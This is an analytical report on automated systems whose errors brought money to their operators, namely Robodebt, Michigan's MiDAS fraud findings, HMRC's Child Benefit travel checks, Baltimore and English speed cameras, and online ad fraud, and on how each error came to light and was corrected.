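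In November 2014, before the forecast reached Cabinet, lawyers inside Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff added that a debt calculated that way might be wrong. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the lawyers' advice to Human Services at the time. But Human Services knew the conclusion by February 2015, when it told ministers in a document that Social Services thought the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the document on 20 February and agreed that the departments should develop the plan.

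By 3 March, the version for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging or the legal risk. Officials wrote that no legislation was needed and that the new approach would not change how they assessed income. Cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

Legislation would have had to change the rules for benefits that people had claimed years earlier, and Parliament might well have refused to pass it. It would also have taken time, and the savings were due to start in that year's budget. Morrison had told an interviewer in January 2015 that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and senior officials in both departments knew that he wanted savings from his portfolio. The savings forecast was therefore one pressure among several. The Commission also gives weight to the minister's public stance and to friction between the two departments.

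### What officials knew, and when

Human Services could have predicted the errors from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* include the Commission's interpretation that, at full scale, about 60% of reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The managers responsible for the scheme judged it by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. False debts raised both figures just as true ones did, and reports to the minister during 2016 described the scheme as a success.

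The scheme went fully online in September 2016, at about 20,000 letters a week, and by Christmas newspapers were reporting many wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the minister in December explaining why averaging produced errors. In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker described further faults to a journalist, including that the system counted some incomes twice because it failed to match an employer's name. Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services by then, dictated comments for the journalist within 15 minutes, but none dealt with the wrong debts. Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements but kept averaging.

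The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry that month. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials gave him the 2014 document and said Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the data, though that step had been in the plan from the start. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

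Welfare recipients could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review a debt, and a number of its members set Robodebts aside because an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. Human Services should have referred such rulings to Social Services, which could have appealed and got a decision that settled the matter for everyone. Instead, Human Services corrected the winner's debt and went on averaging everyone else's pay. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so the next recipient could not know that someone had already won with the same argument.

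In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked the firm to finalise it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months. By then several officials had the flaw in writing, but stopping the scheme would still have meant giving up the budgeted savings.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that two of the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation behaved corruptly. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report clears the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.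 The agency referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. The Royal Commission had been harsher about Morrison, finding that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared within weeks.

### What the government collected and repaid

According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government raised at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, and in May 2020 it announced it would refund the money and cancel the outstanding debts. A class action led to a further settlement of about A$112 million in 2021.

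The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, many of them about what officials knew. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to a new one, which Beach approved in June 2026. On top of the earlier sum, it provides up to A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal costs and administration. Anyone who repaid a false debt can choose a flat A$1,750 or an individual assessment. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Refunds and both settlements total about 1.9 times what the government had collected.

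The scheme saved far less than forecast. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister Bill Shorten quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million to introduce, run and wind back, and that the net cost was A$565 million. That leaves savings of about A$406 million, compared with the A$1.1 billion that officials had forecast from the first three years' files alone. The false debts still count as profitable errors, but officials stayed committed to the scheme because of the savings they expected. The government extended it to more years' files in two successive mid-year budget updates before anyone could have known whether the savings were real.

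### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system also turned mismatched pay records into debts, but it labelled the mismatches as fraud. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin who was paid every two weeks but had to report her income weekly, so she divided each pay cheque by two. Her employer reported what she earned in each week. If she earned $500 one week and $100 the next, for example, she would have reported $300 twice, and neither week would have matched although the total was right. MiDAS recorded this as fraud, and no member of staff reviewed the finding. She had collected $2,000 in benefits, and the state demanded $9,000.

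In Australia the government did the averaging and treated people's exact figures as wrong, whereas in Michigan the claimant did it and the state treated her as a criminal. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which can't be established by comparing two sets of figures, so MiDAS used a questionnaire to try to establish it. The Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* reports that a claimant who had made a mistake could be accused of fraud for choosing "I needed the money" from a menu of explanations. Failing to answer also counted against claimants, including those who never saw the questions because the agency had written to old addresses.

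Michigan's 400% penalty made each of these errors far more profitable than one in Australia, where the penalty was 10%. According to Kohl, the penalty fund grew so quickly that the state's budget writers drew on it to help balance the budget. The agency had also cut about a third of its staff around the time MiDAS arrived. Michigan Future, quoting the news site Bridge Michigan, describes the $52 million system as a way to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review. Reviewing the findings properly would therefore have cost the state both the lost penalties and wages for the staff it had cut. Michigan's legislators came to rely on money already in the fund, while the Australian government counted on Robodebt savings it had not yet made, but in both cases correcting the errors would have left a gap in a budget.

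Several different error figures circulate for MiDAS, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 93% wrong | Fraud findings made by the computer alone, among those the agency had reviewed by 2016 |
| About 44,000 of some 62,000 reversed (71%) | The agency's wider 2017 review, which also took in findings that involved staff |
| 92% wrong | Fraud findings that people appealed, where the appeal confirmed fraud in only 8% of cases |

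The 92% comes from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) and covers only people who appealed. The 71% is probably the best guide to fraud findings as a whole. Staff were involved in thousands of the reversed findings. Taking the decision away from the computer would not have been enough, because staff worked from the same mismatched records and menu answers.

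Officials had reason to suspect a problem within a year of the launch, because the penalty fund's growth meant that either fraud had suddenly surged or the agency was misidentifying it. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) described growing complaints in August 2015, when state officials were still saying that the system saved money and rooted out fraud. The state stopped computer-only findings that year but did not finish reviewing the old ones until two years later. The delay fits the search model, because stopping new errors reduces an agency's future income, while reviewing old ones also leads to refunds.

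The vendor's defence that the system did what the state had asked for has some merit. If the state chose to treat any unexplained mismatch as fraud, software that did so was working as specified. But according to the Sugar Law Center, the state and its vendors refused to disclose the algorithms, so claimants could not find out whether the state or a vendor had chosen the rule that flagged them.

Associated Press' *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit by the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several accused claimants after a settlement. By the state's account, the agreement made its post-2015 practices binding. A separate class action from 2015 concerned the money the state had taken by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Gipson Rankin's *The MIDAS Touch* treats these seizures as a clear case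 of stategraft. The class action ended in a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024), which adds that Rhode Island, Arkansas and Idaho have had similar trouble with automated benefits.

### Child Benefit and the travel records

A British case from 2025 is similar in structure but ended far sooner. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which stops if a parent moves abroad. In 2024 it tested matching its records against the Home Office's airline passenger data to find such parents. Of the 3,656 claims it investigated, 61% were ineligible. HMRC forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years, and the Treasury provided money for staff in the 2024 budget.

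HMRC knew that the data had gaps. Someone who cancelled a trip, or who flew out and came back by ferry, could appear to be abroad. During the pilot, experienced staff first checked the tax records and dropped cases where they found evidence that the parent still had a job in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout in August 2025. HMRC used temporary workers instead, decided that the check was too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It then suspended payments to 23,794 families before asking them for evidence. Those who had travelled to European countries got a 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

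According to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026), HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases by late July 2026 and found about 14,400 of the families eligible, so 61% of the flags in those cases were wrong. In the pilot, HMRC had found 39% of the claims it investigated eligible.

The National Audit Office attributes the decision about the check to staffing and weak oversight and does not blame the forecast. But HMRC had assumed savings of £128 million in the first year, so waiting for the right staff would have delayed money it had already planned on. It saved £60 million. Marks has since told Parliament that the overall saving will be lower than the £350 million in the 2024 budget, and that HMRC is looking for ways to limit the reduction. One proposal is to search further back in time for parents who have left. The first rollout accidentally searched five years back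 instead of one, which made it more likely to catch families whose child was born after the trip. HMRC says the new version will have safeguards against such errors.

A wrongly suspended payment is a weaker example of profitable error than a false debt under Robodebt, because HMRC paid the arrears once a family proved it was eligible. But HMRC ended payments to families that never replied, so the money withheld from an eligible parent who gave up on the form would have counted as a saving.

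### Real overpayments

Officials in all three cases had a real problem. HMRC estimates that it loses £270 million a year, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, to fraud and error. It may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a parent who emigrates can go on collecting for years. HMRC's first rollout found about 9,300 families who were not entitled to the money. About 18,000 of Michigan's fraud findings stood after the 2017 review. One group of claimants in the Robodebt class action owed at least as much as the department had taken from them, once it recalculated their debts properly. Recipients with irregular hours can easily declare the wrong amount by accident.

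HMRC also had a fair argument that writing to fewer than 1% of the 6.9 million families, chosen because something in their data looked odd, would disturb far fewer people than asking all of them to prove their eligibility periodically. Robodebt's defenders had a similar argument about recipients who didn't reply. If the tax office's figures show that someone earned more than they declared, and that person ignores every letter, an average may be the best evidence available.

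That position would be reasonable if Human Services had no better option, but it could still have asked employers, as it had for years. Asking would have cost money and reduced the savings. For small debts it might have cost more than the debt was worth, which is a reason to leave those debts alone. A mismatch in the records is a good reason to ask someone about it, but all three agencies took money or stopped payments on the basis of a mismatch before anyone had checked the answer.

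HMRC's second attempt is some evidence that an agency can check cases first and still recover money. Since March 2026, HMRC has checked employment records first and given families a month to reply before suspending payments. Of about 650 cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The numbers are still small, and the easy cases may have closed first.

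### Who exposed the flaws

Most of the facts about Robodebt were public by January 2017, thanks to recipients, journalists, welfare groups and the Centrelink worker, but it took two Federal Court cases in 2019 to make the government stop. Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, brought the cases with the help of a legal aid service. In Masterton's case, the government's own lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. Instead of defending the method and getting a ruling on it, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero and hoped the case would go away, as it had done with the tribunal decisions. But the lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged pay could not prove a debt by itself. The government settled with Amato in November, and the court formally declared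 that an average was not enough. Shortly before that settlement became final, the minister announced the end of debts based only on averaging. Only the later Royal Commission showed how long officials had known that averaging was not enough.

In Michigan, the pressure came from accused claimants and from lawyers who took their cases without expecting to earn much from any one of them. Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, was an early public critic. The state auditor then found in 2016 that the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. The agency's own reviews, which produced the 93% and 44,000 figures, came after the lawsuits had begun.

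HMRC noticed the problem when calls about the checks rose from 132 in the week of 15 September 2025 to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. Formal complaints about Child Benefit did not increase. Reporters and members of Parliament were raising the issue by then, and HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October. Many of the first reports came from Northern Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* explains that families there often fly from Dublin because it is cheaper. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border, where their return was not recorded. Of the 826 people in Northern Ireland who received HMRC's letters, 744 were entitled to the money.

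## Speed cameras and the error rate a city reports

Deciding whether a car was speeding is simpler than deciding a benefits claim. A speed camera system only has to establish that the car was over the limit at one moment, and it keeps a photograph, so its error rate ought to be easy to work out. In 2012, officials in Baltimore, Maryland, repeatedly said their cameras' error rate was "less than a quarter of one percent". A consultant working for the city later found that more than 10% of the cameras' tickets were wrong.

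### How a camera produces a ticket

Baltimore has changed vendors several times, but the Baltimore City Department of Audits' *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System* sets out how a ticket came about in 2017 and 2018:

1. A radar tracks each passing vehicle and measures its speed. In a school zone, the camera records any vehicle going at least 12 mph over the limit.
2. The camera takes photographs and video of the vehicle from behind.
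3. The vendor looks at the record and decides whether to send it to the city.
4. A city employee or a police officer reviews it. A different police officer then gives final approval.
5. The city posts a $40 ticket to the owner, who can pay or ask for a trial. After 52 days without payment, the city asks the state to suspend the vehicle's registration.

The city earns nothing until the last step, though a vendor paid per ticket may earn money earlier. If a driver contests a ticket, loses and pays at the courthouse, the money goes to the State of Maryland. Baltimore therefore earns the most from drivers who pay without contesting their tickets, whether or not they were speeding.

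Reviewers can easily catch an unreadable number plate or an ambulance on a call, but to catch a wrong speed they would have to measure how far the car moved between two time-stamped pictures. In half a second, a car at 40 mph covers about 29 feet and one at 25 mph covers about 18, so the pictures would be enough to tell them apart. However, the department counted 810,606 violations in ten months, so checking them all would mean measuring about 2,700 a day. The auditors also found a ticket that the same officer had approved at both stages of review.

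### Two error rates for the same cameras

Xerox ran Baltimore's speed cameras from late 2009 to the end of 2012. In the 2012 financial year, the city issued roughly 700,000 speeding tickets. The *Baltimore Sun* documented false speed readings at seven of the 83 cameras. Officials responded that the error rate was less than 0.25%, which would mean fewer than about 1,750 wrong tickets that year.

In February 2013 the city hired URS, a consulting firm, partly to check how accurate the Xerox system had been. URS reviewed nearly 1,000 tickets that 37 of the cameras had issued on one randomly chosen day in 2012. It could confirm that about 64% were correct, judged more than 10% to be wrong, and called another 26% questionable. The city had these results by April 2013 but did not publish them. *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014) made them public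 in January 2014.

If 10% of the year's tickets were wrong, Baltimore sent out 70,000 wrong tickets worth $2.8 million. If the questionable tickets were wrong too, the total would be about 250,000 wrong tickets worth about $10 million.

The errors were also spread very unevenly across the cameras. Twelve of the 37 made none, and 13 had error rates of 10% or more. The rate was 35% at a camera on Caton Avenue, 45% at one on Eastern Avenue and 58% at one on Loch Raven Boulevard.

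In the Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014), the mayor's spokesman, Kevin Harris, called the audit "inconclusive". He denied that the city had kept the public uninformed, noting that it had switched the cameras off, cancelled wrong tickets and paid refunds. His criticism of the audit was reasonable, because one day's tickets may not represent a year's, and with an average of about 27 tickets per camera, the 58% at Loch Raven Boulevard could easily be off by 20 points in either direction.

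But if the true rate had been 0.25%, URS should have found two or three wrong tickets in a sample of that size. It found about a hundred. Xerox had detected a 5.2% error rate at five cameras, about twenty times the city's figure, and took them out of use shortly before its contract ended. The day before Harris called the audit inconclusive, he told the *Sun* that the city had shut the programme down because of "very high error rates".

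### How 10% can look like 0.25%

It is unclear how the city arrived at its figure. It may have counted the tickets that drivers had successfully contested, as if everyone who got a wrong ticket would fight it. If *e* is the share of tickets that are wrong and *s* is the fraction of wrongly ticketed drivers who contest and win, then:

reported error rate = *e* × *s*

With *e* at 10% and *s* at one in forty, the reported rate is 0.25%. Of the 70,000 wrong tickets, 1,750 would appear in the city's figure and 68,250 would not. The same reported figure could come from very different true rates:

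| Wrongly ticketed drivers who contest and win | True share of tickets that are wrong | Wrong tickets out of 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.25% | 1,750 |
| 1 in 4 | 1% | 7,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.5% | 17,500 |
| 1 in 40 | 10% | 70,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 175,000 |

It is believable that only one in forty drivers would contest a $40 ticket. Someone who earns $15 an hour would lose money if a trial took more than two hours and forty minutes, even if they were sure to win. Winning is also far from certain, because most drivers have only their own word as evidence against the radar.

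Measuring errors by counting contested tickets also rewards a city for making tickets hard to contest. If Baltimore held its hearings at a less convenient time and half as many drivers turned up, its reported error rate would halve. If it warned drivers about a faulty camera, the rate would rise because more of them would contest their tickets.

A city that counts only successfully contested tickets as errors can also send its repair crew to the wrong camera. Suppose 10% of one camera's tickets are wrong and one in 20 of the wrongly ticketed drivers wins a contest, while 30% of a second camera's tickets are wrong but only one in 100 of those drivers wins. The reported error rate is 0.5% for the first camera and 0.3% for the second, so the more accurate camera appears to make more errors. This could easily happen if the second camera is in a neighbourhood where fewer people can take a morning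 off to contest a ticket.

### Why the audit stayed secret

City officials said they shut the cameras down within a week of reviewing the audit. By then another company, Brekford, was running them, with problems of its own. The shutdown was expensive, because the programme was billing $28 million a year on 700,000 tickets, ten times the estimated value of the wrong ones. A city that cared only about the income would have kept the cameras running and tried to fix the errors quietly.

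But the shutdown did not help drivers who had already paid, and they needed the audit as evidence. George Nilson, the city's chief lawyer, said that releasing it would break a settlement with Xerox and "create obvious risks and potential exposure for the city". The settlement required Baltimore to pay Xerox $2.3 million for invoices from late 2012, and required both sides to keep their internal evaluations of the disputed issues confidential. Nilson called the audit a critical part of the negotiations.

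The dispute with Xerox may also explain why Baltimore paid for a search at all. By the search condition, an operator that has to pay refunds but no penalty never gains from looking for errors. Baltimore's search could cost up to $278,000, the price of a URS contract that included the audit, and lead to $2.8 million in refunds. But the results also gave the city an argument against Xerox's invoices, and as long as they stayed between the city and Xerox, the city could use them in the negotiations without having to refund most of the drivers.

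Finding the wrong tickets one by one would have made little financial sense. If the whole URS contract had gone to the audit, checking would have cost about $280 a ticket, or nearly $2,800 for each wrong $40 ticket found. Carl Stokes, a city council member, wanted the city to cancel every ticket and repay everyone who had paid, which could have cost up to $28 million. The city could also have refunded everyone ticketed by the worst cameras without further checking. It chose to cancel or refund only the tickets that officials believed were obviously wrong.

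The council later investigated the programme and blamed sloppiness, not corruption. That is probably fair, but the argument about profitable errors doesn't depend on corruption, because even a careless office has less reason to correct mistakes that bring in fines.

### What the city counted in 2018

Baltimore had cameras again by 2017, with a new vendor, American Traffic Solutions. When the city's auditors asked for records of the vendor's errors, the transport department said it did not keep any. Without those records, the city could not tell whether the vendor owed it damages, which Maryland law requires once more than 5% of a year's violations are erroneous.

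The department disputed this finding and calculated an error rate of 2.9%. It added the 11 wrong tickets logged by its ombudsman, who handles complaints, to the 24,226 records that reviewers had rejected, then divided the total by 810,606 violations.

Reviewers had caught almost all of these errors before the records became tickets. This error rate therefore rises when reviewers are careful and would fall close to zero if they approved everything. The 11 ombudsman cases are the only counted errors in which a driver had received a wrong ticket, and they alone would give an error rate of one in 74,000. Neither figure includes wrong tickets that passed both reviews and that drivers then paid. URS could estimate those because it rechecked a sample of tickets the city had already issued.

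The Baltimore City Department of Audits rejected the 2.9% figure on narrower grounds. Maryland's definition of an error covers potential violations the vendor submits for review, but the ombudsman's 11 cases were tickets the city had already issued. Leaving them out would hardly change the figure. A more serious problem with the figure is that Maryland counts only the vendor's technical mistakes as errors, while reviewers may reject a record for other reasons, such as an ambulance on a call.

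No independent laboratory checked the cameras during the period under audit. The contract required a check every year from July 2017, but the first took place in July 2018, and the auditors could not say how well the cameras worked.

The department's monthly reports also overstated speed camera income by about $925,000 and understated red light income by about $542,000, compared with the city's accounts. The department replied that the reports were only for tracking operations. Both mistakes look like ordinary carelessness, and the department gained nothing from either.

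### Cameras that lagged behind the signs

In the English fault, by contrast, the cameras measured speed correctly but applied the wrong limit. On some motorways, overhead signs change the limit with the traffic, and the cameras have to change with them. Lightwood told Parliament that a slight delay between the two systems had left some drivers too little time to respond to a new limit, and that the cameras had caught others under a limit that had already changed.

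If an overhead sign changes from 50 to 70 mph but the camera keeps applying the old limit for a few seconds, it will record an offence for a driver doing 65. A reviewer would see a clear photograph, a readable plate and an accurate speed, and would have no reason to reject the case. The mistake would show only in the timing records for the sign and the camera.

GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts* gives a slightly different account, in which drivers should legally get ten seconds to slow down after the limit changes, and the cameras did not allow for this. It also reports that some drivers used dashcam footage in court to prove they had been under the limit on the sign. Most of Baltimore's drivers had no such record.

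In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what audits the government was carrying out on the cameras that London's boroughs use for other traffic offences. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, answered that camera technology goes through checks and an audit process, which he could not describe in detail, and that the motorway fault came from two systems interacting (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Testing a camera and a sign separately can miss the delay between them.

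The cameras' software upgrade began in 2019, and National Highways told the transport department about the fault in September 2025, so the fault may have lasted six years. The count of 2,650 wrong activations starts only in 2021.

Westall, who reviewed the problem for the Department for Transport, concluded that National Highways and others had missed ten opportunities to bring it under control between January 2025 and the public announcement that December. Ames quotes her list of failings, which includes limited use of data, slow and unclear ownership of the response, a failure to follow the company's own crisis procedures and a limited understanding of the technology. The department set terms for the review that ruled out apportioning blame, supplied Westall's staff and received weekly progress reports. According to a *Daily Mail* report that Ames quotes, ministers had the review from July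 2026 and published it in November.

The repair was also slow. National Highways announced one in December 2025 in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), and Lightwood told Parliament that the Home Office had approved a solution. Ten months later, the roads minister, Justin Madders, still described it as "undergoing thorough testing" in a written answer quoted in Ames's *Speed camera go-slow continues* (2026). In November 2026 the Home Office revoked the cameras' approval.

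### Who gained from the English fault

National Highways did not make money from the errors, because it never received the fines. It does have to handle claims from drivers who can show that a wrong penalty cost them money, for example through the loss of their licence. Highways News' *Thames Valley Police comment on National Highways camera issues* quotes a police statement that the company will run the compensation scheme.

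These claims could come to much more than the fines. Points on a driver's licence raise insurance premiums for years, and one peer asked what the government would offer people who had lost their licence and then their job. Drivers may have trouble proving the cost, since insurers rarely explain why a premium went up. Hendy thought comparing one year's premium with the next would be acceptable evidence if only the points had changed.

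The government owns National Highways and so kept the money, but the fault is unlikely to have been a revenue scheme, because £265,000 over more than four years is a tiny sum for the Treasury. In the same debate, the former chancellor Lord Clarke asked whether some highway authorities were tempted to use variable limits to raise revenue, citing a stretch of the M1 in Bedfordshire that he always found at 60 mph. Hendy denied it and promised to ask about that stretch.

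The police had a small interest in the income from speed awareness courses. But they cancelled many more courses than the fault could have affected, which suggests they were not trying to protect that income.

### When an error lasts without making money

The fault in the English cameras lasted four to six years without making money for the operator, so the age of an error is weak evidence that somebody was profiting from it. The errors that did make money lasted no longer: Robodebt ran for about four years and Michigan's computer-only fraud findings for about two. The comparison is rough, because Robodebt produced hundreds of thousands of false debts and the English cameras fewer than two wrong activations a day, and a large error should come to light sooner.

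The cases differ more in what the operators did once they had reason to know about the errors. National Highways stopped sending data to the police nine months after the first report of a problem. The Australian government kept averaging for nearly three years after newspapers and welfare groups had explained the error. This suggests that profit affects how long an error continues after someone has pointed it out more than how long it stays hidden.

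Baltimore fits this pattern only partly. It earned money from its errors, and it answered the *Sun*'s reporting with a reassuring percentage while it kept issuing tickets. But it stopped issuing them within a week of getting its own audit, giving up future income. It then kept the audit secret, which protected the money it had already collected.

The English case also counts somewhat against the search model, which predicts that an operator will look for a neutral error if exposure would do it enough harm. When the error was exposed, National Highways lost the use of its cameras, a contract and much public trust. Its chief executive, Nick Harris, announced his resignation in January 2026, and Ames suspects a connection. A modest check on the timing of signs and cameras would have been worth paying for even if discovery was unlikely, but managers apparently never made that calculation. Four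 organisations, including the supplier and the police, each handled part of the process, and Westall's criticisms of ownership and understanding suggest the company did not know it had something to look for.

This result is discouraging because England already kept the fines away from the body that runs the cameras, as reformers usually ask. That removed a reason to ignore errors, but it gave no one a reason to look for them.

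### Speeders who got away

The same delay could also let speeding drivers avoid tickets. If the sign drops from 70 to 50 and the camera keeps applying 70, a driver doing 65 is speeding but gets no ticket. AutoSpies' *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets* (2026), a copy of the opening of an *Auto Express* article, mentions a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds that may have had this effect.

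If so, the same software was producing both kinds of error at once. The wrong charges came to light because drivers contested them. The possibility of missed speeders became public only in November 2026, after the wrong charges had prompted extensive testing. The missed speeders were therefore harder to notice for National Highways, which earned nothing either way. A city that kept its fines would at least have had a financial reason to look for missed speeders.

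Auditors often look for errors that lose a city money. In 2018, Baltimore auditors tested 578 red light and speeding tickets and found ten that the owner had not paid and the city had not reported to the state. They warned that the city might lose revenue. The city said most of these cars had temporary plates. In a 2024 audit, New York City's comptroller also found errors that lost the city revenue. The Baltimore auditors ran their test by comparing two sets of records. Testing for wrong tickets would have meant re-examining the speed measurements, which URS had done at much greater expense. So even an auditor with no stake in the income may find mostly errors that lose the operator money.

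Police forces sometimes give up money from wrong tickets. South Australia's police withdrew 8,000 speeding fines worth $4.7 million after a compliance problem with mobile cameras, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026). The fines averaged almost $590, enough to make a driver consider contesting one. In Ireland, Cunningham reports, faults in two fixed cameras led to hundreds of thousands of euros in invalid fines and to the removal of penalty points.

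The double charging in Colorado Springs is the clearest case of an operator reporting its own profitable error. The error was easy to spot and unusually easy to admit. Nobody had to decide whether the radar was right, and the refund was bound to be small because each driver still owed the first ticket.

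## Online advertising, where missed fraud is paid traffic

Each double-charged driver in Colorado Springs had both tickets to compare. A company that buys a million online ads has much less evidence for checking its bill, because it never sees the screens they appeared on and somebody else counts the ads.

Advertising platforms can earn money from two kinds of fraud. In one, bots, which are programs that imitate people, view or click on an honest company's ads, and the company pays as if they were real customers. In the other, the advertiser is a fraudster who pays the platform in full for ads and uses them to take money from the platform's users.

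### How an ad is sold and billed

When someone opens a page with room for an ad, software auctions the space in the moment before the page loads. On a platform such as Facebook, an auction for ads billed by the click works roughly like this:

1. The platform finds advertisers who want to reach somebody like this user.
2. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will click. A $2 bid with a 1% chance is worth 2 cents, so it beats a $3 bid with a 0.5% chance, which is worth 1.5 cents.
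3. The winner pays about as much as it needed to beat the runner-up. Here that is $1.50 a click, since 1% of $1.50 is 1.5 cents.
4. If the user clicks, the platform adds $1.50 to the advertiser's bill.

Other advertisers pay per thousand views. On websites outside the big platforms, more companies share the money, including the site's owner, the exchange that runs the auction and a buying service that bids for the advertiser. The exchange and the buying service usually keep a percentage of what the advertiser spends, so they earn more when more views are counted.

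### Paying for bots

The advertising industry calls views and clicks that don't come from an interested person "invalid traffic". Some of it comes from bots that identify themselves, such as the programs that index pages for search engines. Other bots pose as people, and a site owner who earns money per view may pay for them. Large platforms don't charge advertisers for traffic from bots they recognise, and they credit the advertiser if they find more later. Advertisers therefore get refunds only for the bots that platforms recognise, and the platforms themselves pay those refunds.

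Suppose an advertiser spends $5,000 on a million views, and bots account for 10% of them. The advertiser pays $500 for the bot views. If the exchange and the buying service together keep 30%, they earn $150 from those views and the site owner earns $350.

Many advertisers hire a verification firm to check that people saw their ads. These firms commonly charge by the number of ads they measure, so they also earn a fee when a bot views an ad. That fee is tiny, but an advertiser that learned it was wasting a tenth of its money might buy fewer ads, leaving the firm fewer to measure. On the other hand, a firm that never finds a bot has nothing to sell, and a rival with better detection should win its customers. But customers can't easily tell whose detection is better without a set of views they already know came from bots.

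Adalytics, a research company, used such a set in March 2025. It examined ads that known bots had received, including bots that identify themselves, and found ads from large brands that were using verification tools. DoubleVerify, one of the verification firms, called the report misleading because the firm removes such views from the billable count after an ad has run, and it later sued Adalytics. The objection has some merit, since an ad can reach a bot without the advertiser paying for it, and only the invoices would show whether advertisers paid.

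There is also an argument that platforms don't profit from bots at all, because advertisers adjust their bids. If a real click is worth $1 to an advertiser and it knows that 20% of its clicks are fake, it should bid only 80 cents. The platform then bills 25% more clicks at a price 20% lower, and its income is the same as without the bots. But the advertiser has to know the true share. If *b* is the share of billed clicks that come from bots and *g* is the advertiser's guess, then:

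platform's income, relative to a market without bots = (1 − *g*) / (1 − *b*)

With *b* at 20% and *g* at 5%, the platform earns about 19% more than it would without bots. The formula assumes that competition pushes prices close to what a click is worth, which is only roughly true. Still, it suggests that a platform profits from bots only if advertisers underestimate them, so a platform would lose more by publishing an honest count than it does from the bots.

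### Facebook's inflated figures

In 2016 Facebook disclosed that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had added up everybody's viewing time but divided the total only by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds. If 1,000 people start a video, 600 of them watch for three seconds or more, and the 1,000 watch for 6,000 seconds in total, the true average is 6 seconds, but Facebook's method would have given 10. The company said the error had not affected billing, and in 2019 it settled a lawsuit by advertisers for $40 million.

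A longer dispute concerns "potential reach", the estimate Facebook showed advertisers, before they bought an ad, of how many people it could reach. DZ Reserve, an online shop, and Max Martialis, a seller of weapons accessories, lead a class action against the company, now called Meta. They argue that Facebook presented the figure as a number of people when it counted accounts, including duplicate and fake ones. Their law firm's page on the case, Cohen Milstein's *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, gives the example of Chicago, where the estimate for 18- to 34-year-olds was about four times the number who really had accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Force Advertisers To Arbitrate Claims Over Inflated Metrics* reports that an advertising trade body found the estimates exceeded the population of every US state.

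The lawyers obtained internal messages about the figure. In 2018 the product manager responsible for it proposed a correction, but colleagues rejected it because they expected a "significant" effect on revenue. The manager replied that this was "revenue we should have never made" because it was based on wrong data. MediaPost's *Facebook Emails Reveal Company Knew Of Inflated Metrics, Marketers Argue* takes the exchange from a court filing by the advertisers, who chose which emails to quote. In the same filing, the advertisers alleged a "deliberate decision" to leave fake and duplicate accounts in the count, Insurance Journal (2021) reported.

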